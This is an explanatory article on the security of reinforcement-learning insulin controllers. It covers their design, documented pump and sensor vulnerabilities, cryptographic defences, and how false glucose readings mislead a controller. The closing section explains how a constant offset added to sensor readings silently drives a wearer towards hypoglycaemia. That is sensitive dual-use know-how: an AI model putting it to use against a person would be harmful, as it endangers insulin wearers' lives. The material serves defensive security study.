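# Security of reinforcement-learning artificial pancreas systems against manipulated sensor and command data

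## How an artificial pancreas works and what reinforcement learning changes

An artificial pancreas, which clinicians also call automated insulin delivery, is a set of body-worn devices that measures glucose and delivers insulin automatically. It is used mainly by people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies cannot make insulin. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) reports glucose about every five minutes, a controller calculates the next dose from those readings and past doses, and a pump delivers it. Most controllers in use follow formulas or models that engineers designed by hand. Researchers have also trained controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its dosing through trial and error, usually on simulated patients.

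Both kinds of controller rely on glucose readings from a sensor and send dose commands to a pump. If someone alters either in transit, the pump may deliver too much insulin or too little. A small body of research measures how badly learned controllers perform under such manipulation and how well various defences work.

### Once round the loop

Each cycle starts with the sensor, which sits under the skin and measures glucose in the interstitial fluid, the fluid between cells. The sensor sends the reading to the pump, a phone or a separate receiver. Changes in blood glucose take time to reach the interstitial fluid, so the reading lags behind blood glucose whenever it changes quickly. According to Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, this delay matters most during meals and physical activity.

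The controller computes a dose from the new value and earlier ones, which show the direction and speed of change. The pump then delivers that dose of rapid-acting insulin under the skin. For most of the day this is a small amount of background insulin, called the basal dose. A larger single dose, for a meal or to bring down a high reading, is called a bolus. The cycle repeats when the next reading arrives five minutes later. The manufacturer MiniMed (2026) advertises automatic adjustments and correction doses at the same interval.

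Insulin works much more slowly than that. Rapid-acting insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to peak, according to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* describes the default adult setting in Loop, an open-source do-it-yourself controller, as a peak at 75 minutes and a total action of six hours. Six hours is 72 five-minute cycles, so at any moment the wearer's glucose is responding to dozens of past doses, while the latest has barely begun to act. A good controller tracks this active insulin ("insulin on board") because glucose can still be high when there is already enough insulin under the skin to bring it down.

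Too much insulin is a more urgent danger than too little. It can cause hypoglycaemia (glucose below 70 mg/dL), which can lead to coma or death the same day. Too little insulin can cause hyperglycaemia (glucose above 180 mg/dL), which damages organs over years, and a severe shortage can bring on ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of ketones. Controllers are usually scored by time in range, the share of time glucose stays between those two limits.

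A pump can stop delivering insulin, but it cannot take back what it has already delivered, which keeps acting for hours. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (Bequette, Cameron and colleagues, 2016) lists this one-sided action among the basic difficulties of the control problem, along with the unequal risks. Earlier hospital systems such as the Biostator could lower glucose with insulin and raise it with glucose or glucagon, a hormone that counteracts insulin (Kovatchev, 2009, *In Silico Preclinical Trials*). An ordinary wearable pump holds only insulin, so the remedy for an overdose has to come from outside the loop, usually from a wearer who notices in time and eats some carbohydrate.

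### PID control, model predictive control and the problem of meals

Two older families of controller set the standard that learned ones have to beat. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which engineers use in all sorts of machinery, computes the dose as a weighted sum:

dose = kP × (distance from target now) + kI × (accumulated distance over time) + kD × (rate of change)

The three weights are tuning constants. The method is simple and transparent, but it reacts only after glucose has changed, and insulin acts slowly, so the correction comes late.

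Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the wearer to forecast glucose under different sequences of doses and picks the sequence that keeps the forecast closest to target. It delivers only the first dose of that sequence, then repeats the calculation at the next step with fresh data. Control-IQ+, a current commercial algorithm, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's November 2026 press release, *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World’s First and Only Tubeless AID*. In a randomised crossover study that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues review, people spent 74.4% of the time in range under personalised MPC and 63.7% under PID, with no significant difference in time below 70 mg/dL. MPC's weakness is its dependence on the model. If the wearer's insulin sensitivity or habits drift away from it, the forecasts and doses get worse.

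Meals are the hardest disturbance for any of these methods. Most commercial systems are therefore hybrid, which means they adjust basal insulin automatically but rely on the wearer to announce each meal and estimate its carbohydrate. People sometimes forget to announce a meal or misjudge the carbohydrate. A fully automatic system must instead detect meals from the data. Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, reviewed 69 studies of algorithms for this task and found typical detection times of 25 to 40 minutes, though much of the evidence came from simulation. MiniMed still describes its fully closed-loop technology as investigational.

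### How RL4BG learns to dose

Reinforcement learning does not need a hand-written model of the wearer. The designer specifies what the program observes, which actions it can take and the numerical reward it receives after each action. Over many trials, training adjusts the program to favour actions that earn more reward. The resulting function from observation to action is called the policy.

The main security study in this field attacks a controller from Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, whose public code bears the name RL4BG. Its formal starting point is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P for how an action changes the state, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The aim is a policy π that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards,

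E[ Σ γ^t · R(s_t, π(s_t)) ]

where s_t is the state at step t. Fox and colleagues set γ to 0.99. With five-minute steps, a reward about five and three-quarter hours away then counts half as much as an immediate one, which suits a drug that acts over hours.

An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the controller has access to the full state, but no one can measure the full state of a human body. Fox and colleagues therefore used the partially observable version. The true state consists of 13 numbers inside a simulator, including the glucose in the stomach and the insulin under the skin that has not yet been absorbed. The policy receives only a noisy view of this state, made up of the last four hours of CGM readings and insulin doses at five-minute resolution, or 48 of each. There are no meal announcements, so the policy can detect a meal only from these 96 numbers.

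The four-hour input history is shorter than the six hours of insulin action that Loop assumes, so it omits older doses that still have some effect. Fox and colleagues tried longer histories and saw no benefit in their simulator, but they warn that real life may differ.

The simulator is the UVA/Padova model, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova. It represents digestion, glucose and insulin as connected compartments, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts it as a substitute for animal trials of glucose controllers. RL4BG uses an open-source version with 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults) and adds a randomised meal schedule. Almost every result on learned glucose control comes from this model or a related one.

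#### The reward

For the reward, Fox and colleagues took the negative of a risk score from Magni, Raimondo and colleagues (2007), in *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes*. With b for glucose in mg/dL and ln for the natural logarithm, the Magni risk function is

risk(b) = 10 · [ c0 · ( (ln b)^c1 − c2 ) ]²

with c0 = 3.5506, c1 = 0.8353 and c2 = 3.7932. The score is zero near 139 mg/dL and reaches 25 at both 70 and 280. A fall of about 70 points from the best value therefore costs as much as a rise of about 140, which builds the greater urgency of low glucose into training.

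The RL4BG paper prints this formula differently, applying c0 to the logarithm term alone and giving its value as 3.35506. With that formula, the risk is about 553 at 70 mg/dL and 1,087 at 280, although Fox and colleagues state that both should be 25. The original definition by Magni and colleagues applies the multiplier to the whole bracket and sets the parameters so that 70 and 280 both score 25. Correcting the bracket but keeping 3.35506 gives about 22 at both levels. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) uses 3.5506, as does the public code of *Offline RL for Safer Glucose Control*. That value gives 25 at both levels, so 3.35506 is almost certainly a misprint. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* repeats the misprint but corrects the bracket. If the RL4BG experiments also used the smaller constant, every risk score in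 them would be about 11% too low, but the ranking of the controllers would not change.

Because the reward is never positive, a policy could score well by killing the simulated patient early. The simulation ends when glucose leaves the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL, and the policy then stops losing points. Fox and colleagues prevented this with a penalty of 100,000 for any run that ends that way.

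#### Training and dose size

RL4BG trains with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that uses several neural networks. The actor network is the policy. A critic network estimates how much long-run reward a given dose will bring in a given situation, and training shifts the actor towards doses with high estimates. "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness, which keeps the policy exploring during training. The actor maximises R + αH, where R is the reward, H (the entropy) measures how spread out the actor's choices are, and α sets the weight of the bonus. At test time Fox and colleagues removed the randomness by using the mean action, so the same 96 numbers always produce the same dose.

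Training from scratch took about 16.5 years of simulated data for each virtual patient. Nobody could gather that much data from a real person, and the early stages would be dangerous because the program learns which doses are poor by trying them. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the same reason for training in a simulator first.

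How the controller converts the actor's output into an insulin dose matters a good deal for security. A function first limits the output to between −1 and 1. Negative values, which make up half of this range, mean no insulin. Positive values scale up to a patient-specific maximum, ω = 43.2 × bas, where bas is the patient's basal rate in the simulator. Fox and colleagues chose the factor so that the largest dose in one five-minute step roughly equals a normal meal bolus, because a controller without meal announcements must be able to cover a meal by itself. The scaling also lowered median risk on four difficult patients, from 11.23 without it to 9.92.

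But the limit applies to each step separately, so the scaling doesn't prevent repeated meal-sized doses five minutes apart. The policy receives its recent doses as input and normally learns to limit further doses, though this learned restraint depends on accurate input. A fixed limit on the total dose would have to come from a separate safety layer.

Zhu and colleagues designed a much more cautious controller. It picks from five options, from no basal insulin to twice the normal basal rate, so a wrong output can at most double a slow infusion. A standard calculator sets the meal bolus from the wearer's carbohydrate estimate, which means the wearer still has to announce meals. A simple rule also suspends basal insulin when glucose reads below 80 mg/dL.

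### What RL4BG achieved

Fox and colleagues tested each method for 3,000 simulated days per patient, or 90,000 days in all. The comparison methods were PID, PID with announced meals, and a "basal-bolus" routine that imitates a careful person who counts carbohydrates and doses by the standard formula. The table gives medians except in the last column, which reports catastrophic failures, defined as ten-day runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL.

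| Controller | Meals announced | Risk | Time in range | Below 70 mg/dL | Above 180 mg/dL | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | No | 8.86 | 71.7% | 1.98% | 24.7% | 0.12% |
| RL4BG, trained from scratch | No | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.73% | 26.2% | 0.07% |
| Basal-bolus | Yes | 8.34 | 71.1% | 2.60% | 23.9% | 0.26% |
| PID with meals | Yes | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.23% | 18.7% | 0.00% |
| RL4BG with meals | Yes | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.00% | 22.4% | 0.00% |

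The main result in the abstract is a fall in median risk from 8.34 with basal-bolus dosing to 4.24 with a version of RL4BG that also receives automatic meal boluses. Both methods use meal announcements. The fair comparison for the fully automatic version is with plain PID, where risk falls from 8.86 to 6.50. Time in range improves by one percentage point, and time above 180 mg/dL increases slightly. The lower risk comes from avoiding low glucose, which the risk score weights most heavily.

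RL4BG also reacts faster to food. It delivered 54.7% of the day's insulin in the hour after meals, compared with 48.5% for basal-bolus dosing and 47.3% for PID with meals, even though both of those methods received meal information and RL4BG had only the glucose trace. This reliance on the trace makes it vulnerable, because it would respond to a false trace shaped like a meal as if the person had eaten. Researchers have since attacked RL4BG through false readings.

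Even without an attacker, the policy could fail badly, and the failures were easy to miss. Performance fluctuated during training, so the failure rate depended on which version of each network was kept. When Fox and colleagues kept the final version, 44.56% of test runs ended in catastrophic failure. Choosing the version with the lowest risk on separate validation data reduced this to 19.39%, and first discarding any version that had let validation glucose fall below 30 mg/dL reduced it to 0.07%. A variant that adapts a trained policy to a new patient failed in 20 of 9,000 test runs, but a smaller test on more than 12 years of simulated data would have found no failures. Unlike real people, the simulated patients never eat in response to low glucose, so these rates probably overstate the danger to an alert wearer. They still show that good average performance is weak evidence of how a policy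 handles rare inputs, which an attacker can supply deliberately.

RL4BG is also no longer the best learned controller. In *Fully-Automated Patient-Agnostic Diabetes Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Milton and Lieck (2024) reported 80.3% time in range for a single policy on virtual patients it had not trained on, compared with 77.3% for individually tuned PID and 72.7% for the RL4BG approach. Security results for RL4BG therefore describe one design from 2020, and how far they apply to newer policies has to be tested.

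### Learned controllers in 2026

Reinforcement learning for insulin dosing is still mostly studied in simulation. Emerson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such controllers were still unsuitable for real-world use, in part because they lacked features of simpler systems, such as accounting for the wearer's preferences. Some studies now use recorded human data. Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, trained a dosing policy on eight weeks of records from 12 people. They reported 64% time in range, but the policy did not dose anyone, so that figure depends on predicted glucose.

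Researchers at the University of Virginia took another route and trained a neural network to imitate their existing MPC algorithm. They compared the two in a randomised crossover trial with 15 adults, which UVA (2024) presented as the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that participants spent 86.1% of the time in range with the network and 87.5% with the original, and that the network needed a sixth of the computation. A later network of this type, AIDANET, ran without meal announcements for a week in six adults and kept them in range 67.7% of the time. It takes up only 11 kilobytes, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of October 2026.

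Each network copies a controller whose behaviour engineers already understood, rather than learning by reinforcement. In a retrospective check, 99% of AIDANET's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original controller's. These trials are good evidence that a neural network can run an insulin pump for a short time under normal conditions. They did not test a policy that found its own dosing strategy in a simulator, or any network with tampered inputs.

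Learned components can also work alongside a conventional controller. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) added a neural-network meal detector to an MPC system and tested it in people. The detector identified 83.3% of meals, after about 26 minutes on average, and 16.6% of its detections were false. A detection triggers a meal dose, so even this more conservative design can deliver a substantial amount of insulin based on a pattern in the data.

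### Terms from computer security

Data has integrity if the receiver gets what the genuine sender sent, unaltered and at the right time. It has availability if it arrives when the receiver needs it. (Security engineers add confidentiality, which protects the wearer's privacy but does not affect the dose.)

False data injection and replay are both attacks on integrity. In false data injection, the attacker replaces or shifts a genuine reading or command, and the receiver acts on the false value. In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine message and resends it later, when it is no longer true. Denial of service attacks availability by stopping readings or commands from arriving or taking effect. Integrity is generally the more pressing concern in an insulin loop, because a false dose command can cause an overdose, while a lost one usually means missing insulin. However, a loss of availability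 also causes an overdose if the blocked message is a command to stop and the pump keeps running while glucose falls.

Studies of attacks also differ in the access and knowledge they assume the attacker has. Access means the points in the loop that the attacker can read or change, such as the sensor's transmissions, the dose commands or the training data. Knowledge means how much the attacker understands about the controller. A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and all its parameters, a black-box attacker can at most observe its inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between, perhaps the type of algorithm but not the trained parameters. Researchers often assume white-box knowledge because it comes closest to the worst case. An attack that does the same damage with only black-box knowledge is more worrying, because far more people could carry it out.

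## Where readings and commands can be intercepted, and how the links are protected

An attacker who wants to change someone's insulin dose must gain access to some part of the loop. Readings and commands pass through several devices, often by radio, and some of those devices are much easier to access than others.

*Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025) reviews proposed attacks on artificial pancreases and proposed defences. Niu and Lam searched five databases for work published between 2010 and February 2025, kept 53 papers and found 23 more by following citations. They group attacks by whether they compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also separate attacks that need no understanding of insulin dosing, such as jamming a radio link, from "process-aware" attacks. In a process-aware attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the controller to choose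 small changes that stay within normal limits but still do harm, such as registering a meal the wearer never ate.

Niu and Lam also rate how much capability each attack requires. They rate replay as low, altering messages in transit as medium, and attacks that need inside knowledge of the controller as high. Their table of "documented malicious attacks" has 16 entries, but none is an attack on a wearer. Fourteen come from the research literature, three of them without an experiment, and the other two are a manufacturer's notices about weaknesses in its own products.

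### Points of access around the loop

| Point in the loop | Access an attacker needs | What a change there affects |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose sensor | Physical contact, or a way to disturb the sensor from close by | The reading itself, before any device transmits it |
| Link from sensor to controller | A radio within range and a message that the controller will accept | What the controller takes to be the current glucose |
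| Phone or other controller | Malicious software, or the unlocked device in hand | Stored readings and doses, settings, alarms and the dosing algorithm |
| Cloud service | A stolen login or a breach of the server, from anywhere | What relatives and clinicians see, and in some systems the dose |
| Meal entry | Use of the app or the pump's menu | The meal bolus |
| Link from controller to pump | A radio within range and a command that the pump will accept | The dose |
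| Pump | Physical access or altered software | Actual delivery, dose limits and alarms |

Not every system has all seven. In the MiniMed 670G, the first commercial hybrid system, the algorithm runs inside the pump (Anandhakrishnan and Hussain, 2024, *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*). Sensor readings travel by radio, but the automatic dose commands never leave the pump. CamAPS FX, another commercial system, runs on the wearer's Android phone and sends its commands to the pump over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio standard that uses little power. This adds a second radio link to protect. It also puts the dosing decision on a general-purpose computer with an internet connection, which malware can reach from any distance, whereas a radio attacker has to be nearby.

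The phone is also where a single intrusion can do the most damage. Niu and Lam describe attackers altering stored records, changing the algorithm's logic, or setting off so many false alarms that the wearer turns them off. In RL4BG, one false stored value would stay in the four-hour input history for 48 consecutive dosing decisions.

Cloud services mostly carry data outwards, so that a parent or doctor can follow the wearer's glucose. A false value there could lead someone to change a setting, but it would not enter the loop directly. However, Anandhakrishnan and Hussain list several open-source systems, including OpenAPS, that can take readings from certain sensors through Nightscout, a cloud-based project for sharing diabetes data. In these systems, a reading altered in the cloud could change the dose.

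In a hybrid system, a false meal entry triggers insulin for food the patient did not eat. RL4BG has no meal entry to falsify, so an attacker would have to imitate a meal by sending false glucose readings over the sensor link.

### Weaknesses in real products

In 2011, Li, Raghunathan and Jha showed that an outsider could take over the radio link of a commercial insulin system. They worked out its radio protocol and could then eavesdrop, replay messages and send new commands with off-the-shelf equipment. According to Niu and Lam, the system used no standard cryptography. They put the range in early experiments of this kind at 20 metres or more, and mention an engineer who showed at a 2012 security conference that a command for a fatal dose could be sent from 300 feet (about 90 metres). In 2016, Marin and colleagues reverse-engineered the radio traffic between another pump and all its accessories.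 The attackers in these experiments sent commands directly to a pump, with no dosing algorithm involved. Niu and Lam call both products early automated systems, but the first commercial hybrid system only arrived in 2016.

Reverberi and Oswald (2017) attacked the sensor side, which matters more for a learned controller. They found that the Dexcom G4, a widely used CGM, sent its readings without cryptographic protection. They could track the wearer, jam the transmissions and forge readings. A controller that received those readings could not have told forged values from real ones.

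In October 2016, Animas, a pump maker owned by Johnson & Johnson, warned users of its OneTouch Ping that someone nearby could trigger a dose by exploiting the unencrypted link between the pump and its remote control.

#### Medtronic's remote controllers, 2018

Medtronic's first notice of this kind concerned a remote controller, similar to a key fob, that wearers of its MiniMed 508 and Paradigm pumps could use to give themselves a bolus. An outside researcher had reported the problem in May 2018, according to Health Canada's *Paradigm Insulin Infusion pumps Remote programmer*. Someone nearby could record the remote's signal during a bolus and play it back later to make the pump deliver insulin again. Medtronic (2018) pointed out that the attack works only if the wearer has switched on the remote feature, which is off by default, and registered a remote. The attacker must also be nearby when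 the wearer uses the remote and again when replaying the signal, and the wearer must then ignore the pump's alert. Niu and Lam's "low" rating for this attack reflects the skill it takes and leaves out most of these conditions.

Medtronic at first advised wearers to turn off the remote-control feature when they were not using it. In October 2021 it told them to stop using the remotes and return them. The FDA's *Medtronic Recalls Remote Controllers Used with Paradigm and 508 MiniMed Insulin Pumps* (2021) lists this as a Class I recall, the most serious type. The recall covered more than 31,000 devices in the United States, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek.

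#### The pumps themselves, 2019

*Medtronic MiniMed 508 and Paradigm Series Insulin Pumps*, a June 2019 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a broader weakness in the pumps' radio protocol, which did not properly check who was sending a message or whether the sender had permission. An attacker within radio range could read, change, inject or replay data, and so alter settings and control insulin delivery. CISA scored the severity at 7.1 out of 10 and said that an attack would take a high level of skill and could not come over the internet.

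Medtronic could not fix these pumps with new software, so the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) advised wearers to switch to a better-protected model, and Medtronic offered replacements. About 4,000 people in the United States were using the affected pumps, according to the American Hospital Association (2019). The FDA put this recall in Class II, a less serious class than the recall of the remotes, even though the pump weakness gave an attacker more control and did not depend on an optional accessory.

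Some people had a reason to keep an insecure pump. Anandhakrishnan and Hussain explain that enthusiasts built the first open-source closed loops by exploiting the same kind of loophole in the radio link, when no commercial system was available. Every Medtronic model that they list as compatible with OpenAPS is also on CISA's list of affected pumps, at least in its older software versions. The weakness that led to the recall also made those pumps useful to this community. Niu and Lam class such "do-it-yourself hacking" as a threat to confidentiality, but that label seems odd for people who want to read and use their own data. The greater risk to them is that the pump also accepts commands from strangers. Newer open-source systems can also work with Bluetooth pumps, so this reason for keeping an old one has weakened.

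Medtronic wrote to the remaining users again in January 2023. Niu and Lam date the recall to that month, but the letter, Medtronic's *URGENT* (2023), states that the issue is the one from June 2019. Its advice is milder than the FDA's had been, since it tells wearers that they do not have to replace the pump but should follow a list of precautions. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT723K Insulin Pump* (2020) still listed the recall of that model as open in May 2026, so Medtronic had not yet corrected or removed every unit.

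#### The 600 series, 2022

In September 2022, MiniMed (2022) warned users of its 600 series, which includes the automated 670G, that someone nearby could gain access to the pump while it was pairing with another component. Pairing is the step in which two devices establish that they belong together. Someone who gained access then could later cause an unwanted bolus, or slow or stop insulin delivery. The company found the problem in its own testing and said that nobody could exploit it over the internet.

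This gives attackers far fewer chances than the older pumps did, because wearers seldom pair devices and can do it at home. The company told them to pair at home and to turn off the remote bolus feature permanently, but no one had to replace a pump. The feature was on by default, although on the 670G it does not work while the pump is in automatic mode.

#### Whether anyone has been harmed

None of these sources reports an injury from an attack. The FDA knew of no harm from the 2019 pump weakness, and SecurityWeek reports that neither the FDA nor Medtronic knew of any from the remotes. *Hospital Diabetes Meeting 2020* (Umpierrez, Rushakoff and colleagues, 2020) summarises a talk in which the diabetes-security specialist David Klonoff said that no one had reported patient harm from a cybersecurity breach of a diabetes device. For the 600 series, Reuters' *FDA warns of cybersecurity risk with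 certain Medtronic insulin pumps* (2022) says that the FDA was unaware of any related reports. In the latest of these statements, a letter of January 2023, Medtronic said it had received no confirmed reports of anyone taking control of the older pumps.

These statements all depend on someone noticing an attack and reporting it, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Severe low glucose is a familiar danger of insulin treatment, and a wearer who finds an unexplained bolus in the pump's history may blame a mistaken button press. Small changes to readings would be even harder to recognise. Still, more than a decade has passed since the first public demonstrations without a known victim, so attacks are probably very rare. This may be partly because an attacker must get close to one particular person and has little to gain financially.

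#### Newer systems

Products now on the market have better protection, at least according to their manufacturers. Niu and Lam list device authentication and message encryption for Tandem's Control-IQ and for Omnipod 5, and encrypted data with a secured Bluetooth protocol for the DBLG1 system. For the Medtronic 780G, they found only a general commitment to security. The manufacturers' descriptions include little about how well each company manages its keys. Most of these systems communicate over Bluetooth Low Energy, which Niu and Lam describe as vulnerable to replay and to man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker sits between two devices and relays altered messages. Manufacturers can add their own protection on top of Bluetooth, so a product that uses it is not necessarily insecure.

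### Encryption, authentication and freshness

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. On its own, it protects the wearer's privacy more than the dose, because with some methods an attacker who cannot read a message can still flip bits in it, and the pump would then decrypt it to a different number.

Message authentication prevents this. Both devices hold the same secret key. The sender combines the key with the message to compute a short code and attaches it:

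tag = MAC(key, counter, message)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key cannot work out the right tag for a changed reading or dose.

The counter stops replays if it goes up with every message and the pump refuses any value it has already accepted. Encryption and the tag can't stop them, because a recorded command is genuine and its tag stays correct. Li and colleagues proposed a similar protection, called a rolling code, in 2011, seven years before Medtronic's notice about replayed boluses. It works like a garage-door remote. The remote encrypts a counter that advances with each press, and the pump accepts only values within a certain range, which allows for presses it never received. Niu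 and Lam warn that this gives only weak authentication and is no stronger than its cipher. Researchers have broken KeeLoq, one cipher used for rolling codes.

A counter also cannot show that a message is recent. An attacker might block a reading, keep it for 20 minutes and then release it, and its number would still be the next in the sequence. If glucose had been falling in the meantime, the reading would be too high. To detect the delay, the receiver needs a trustworthy time stamp or must send a random value that the reply has to include.

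Marin and colleagues based their repairs on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), as did Reverberi and Oswald. AES is a widely trusted cipher that uses the same key for encryption and decryption. That key must be secret, because anyone who obtains it can produce valid messages, although Niu and Lam call it "public". Public-key methods avoid sharing a secret in advance but need longer keys and more computation. The public-key method in the review used 1,024-bit keys, which are shorter than current security practice allows.

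These protections do not prevent jamming, because a jammer does not need a key. Reverberi and Oswald added randomly changing frequencies to their repaired protocol, which defeats a simple jammer on a narrow band but not a powerful one that covers the whole range. When jamming succeeds, the controller has to operate without data for a while, as it already does when a wall or the wearer's body blocks the signal.

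### What protection costs

A CGM sends 288 readings a day from a small battery. Marin and colleagues found that authenticating messages used more energy than encrypting them, because the tag adds data that the radio has to send. A glucose value fits into two bytes, while a full AES-based tag takes 16. Marin and colleagues saved energy by shortening the messages and sending fewer of them. A closed loop limits how few messages the CGM can send, because with fewer readings the controller detects a fall in glucose later.

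Other researchers have looked for cryptography that needs less computation. In 2020, Cooke and colleagues proposed the cipher ForkAE for artificial pancreases. It encrypts and authenticates in one operation and needs less computation than AES. Kwon and colleagues (2024) designed a protocol in which both devices prove their identity, with 35.7% less computation than Bluetooth Low Energy. These reductions come from research prototypes, so their effect on the battery life of a commercial sensor is uncertain.

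Homomorphic encryption, one of the more computationally demanding protections, allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Weng and colleagues (2023) ran a PID controller this way, so that anyone who stole the controller or inspected its data would learn nothing about the wearer's glucose. The keys take up hundreds of kilobytes or more. The scheme also cannot divide or compare two numbers, and even a simple rule such as "suspend insulin below 80 mg/dL" requires a comparison. These limits would make it hard to run a large neural network on a wearable device.

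Checking a sender's identity also takes energy, so an attacker can drain the battery by repeatedly sending false requests. To prevent this in medical implants, Strydis and colleagues (2013) proposed a separate security processor that handles each new request. Until the requester has proved its identity, the processor runs on energy from the requester's radio signal instead of the implant's battery.

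Pumps that no longer receive updates need external protection. MedMon, a device that Zhang and colleagues described in 2013, monitors all radio traffic around the wearer and jams any transmission with an abnormal signal or abnormal content. In their test, it caught every unauthorised command in about 2.5 milliseconds. However, the wearer has to carry it in addition to their other devices and may have to confirm genuine commands often.

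### Short-range links and emergencies

Another approach is to shorten the link's range so that an attacker has to come very close. Li and colleagues suggested sending data through the wearer's own body, which acts as a weak conductor. This uses less power than radio and leaves little for an eavesdropper across the room to pick up, but body conductivity and movement can disturb the signal. Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested a visible-light channel for controlling access to a pump. Light does not pass through walls, so an attacker would have to stand in view. Clothing and bright surroundings interfere with the light signal, so Niu and Lam think it suits hospitals better than daily life. A short range also does not identify the sender, and someone sitting next to the wearer on a train may be close enough to attack.

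Strict access control can shut out a paramedic who needs to know the pump's recent doses but does not have the key, and the wearer may be unconscious. Emergency access for any clinician would require a master key or a bypass, which an attacker could also look for. A short-range channel is a compromise that lets anyone who can touch the patient read the data. Kim and colleagues designed a protocol for artificial pancreases with emergencies in mind and tested it on two development boards and a phone.

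The dilemma is less severe for a body-worn pump than for an implant. A paramedic who only wants to stop the insulin can disconnect the pump by hand without a key. The record of how much insulin is still acting stays locked, but a blood glucose test gives enough information to start treatment.

### False data from a genuine device

Authentication confirms which device sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that its content is true. If a wearer rolls onto the sensor while asleep, the pressure can push the reading down while blood glucose stays the same, and the transmitter will attach a valid tag to the wrong number. Deliberate interference with a sensor can go undetected for the same reason. Park and colleagues (2016) saturated a sensor on a medical infusion pump with infrared light, and the pump delivered up to 3.33 times the intended amount of fluid. That sensor did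 not measure glucose, but the same limit applies to glucose sensors. Cryptography cannot detect a reading that was already wrong before the message was sent.

A compromised phone is worse because it holds the authentication keys or can at least use them. Malware that alters the dosing algorithm produces an overdose command in the usual format, with the right counter and a correct authentication tag. Storing the key in tamper-resistant hardware prevents its theft, but the malware can still use that hardware to authenticate a false command. Fingerprint or voice checks could stop an unexpected bolus, but wearers can't approve an automatic dose every five minutes, day and night.

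Fixed limits in the pump will block an extreme command, but not doses that are ordinary in size and wrong for the person at that moment, such as those Levy-Loboda and colleagues (2022) simulated. User manuals make the wearer responsible for much of the remaining monitoring. But many sensors have no display of their own, so the wearer relies on the glucose value shown on the phone, and a compromised phone can show a normal value when the real one is not. A finger-prick test would reveal the difference, but a wearer who sees a normal value has little reason to take one.

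## What false glucose readings do to a reinforcement-learning controller

RL4BG gets information about the wearer's glucose only from sensor readings. If a reading is false, the policy can compare it only with older readings and the doses already given. The damage also takes time to develop, because a false reading stays in the policy's input for four hours and the insulin it triggers keeps acting for about six.

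### How the harm builds up

Suppose a wearer's glucose is steady at 120 mg/dL and someone starts replacing each reading with a much higher value. The first false value enters the policy's input as the newest of 48 readings, where it raises the apparent glucose level and creates a steep apparent rise, like the one after a meal. The policy responds with a larger dose. The limit set by Fox and colleagues allows a single five-minute step to deliver as much insulin as the wearer's normal background delivery provides in 3.6 hours.

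At the next step that dose joins the dose history, which is still accurate. The policy normally holds back when a large recent dose is followed by falling glucose, but the false readings don't fall. In the simulator where the policy learned, glucose that stayed high despite plenty of insulin usually meant the gut was still absorbing a large meal, so the policy will probably keep dosing. Meanwhile true glucose starts to drop, and nothing in the input reflects the drop.

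The table follows the first extra dose while the false readings continue, using Loop's default figures for how long insulin acts.

| Time since the first false reading | False values among the 48 readings | Insulin from the first extra dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1 | Just delivered |
| 15 minutes | 4 | Starting to act |
| 75 minutes | 16 | At its peak |
| 4 hours | 48 | Still acting, but gone from the dose history |
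| 6 hours | 48 | Used up |

After four hours, the policy's input no longer contains any genuine readings. The first excessive doses also begin to drop out of the input while they are still lowering glucose.

A closed loop normally corrects its own mistakes: too much insulin lowers glucose, and the lower reading reduces the next dose. If the attacker holds the reading at one value, that correction stops working, because the reading no longer depends on the wearer's body at all. A constant offset is different. The readings still rise and fall with true glucose, so the loop keeps correcting, but it steers towards the wrong level. PID control shows this most simply. Its accumulated term stops changing only when reported glucose equals the target, so if the attacker adds an offset δ to every reading, glucose settles between meals at

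true glucose = target − δ

If the target is 120 mg/dL and the attack adds 50 to each reading, the wearer ends up at 70, on the edge of hypoglycaemia, while the screen shows 120. Niu and Lam note that this kind of attack requires little knowledge of the patient or the controller. It is also hard to detect, because the shifted readings still rise and fall with the real ones.

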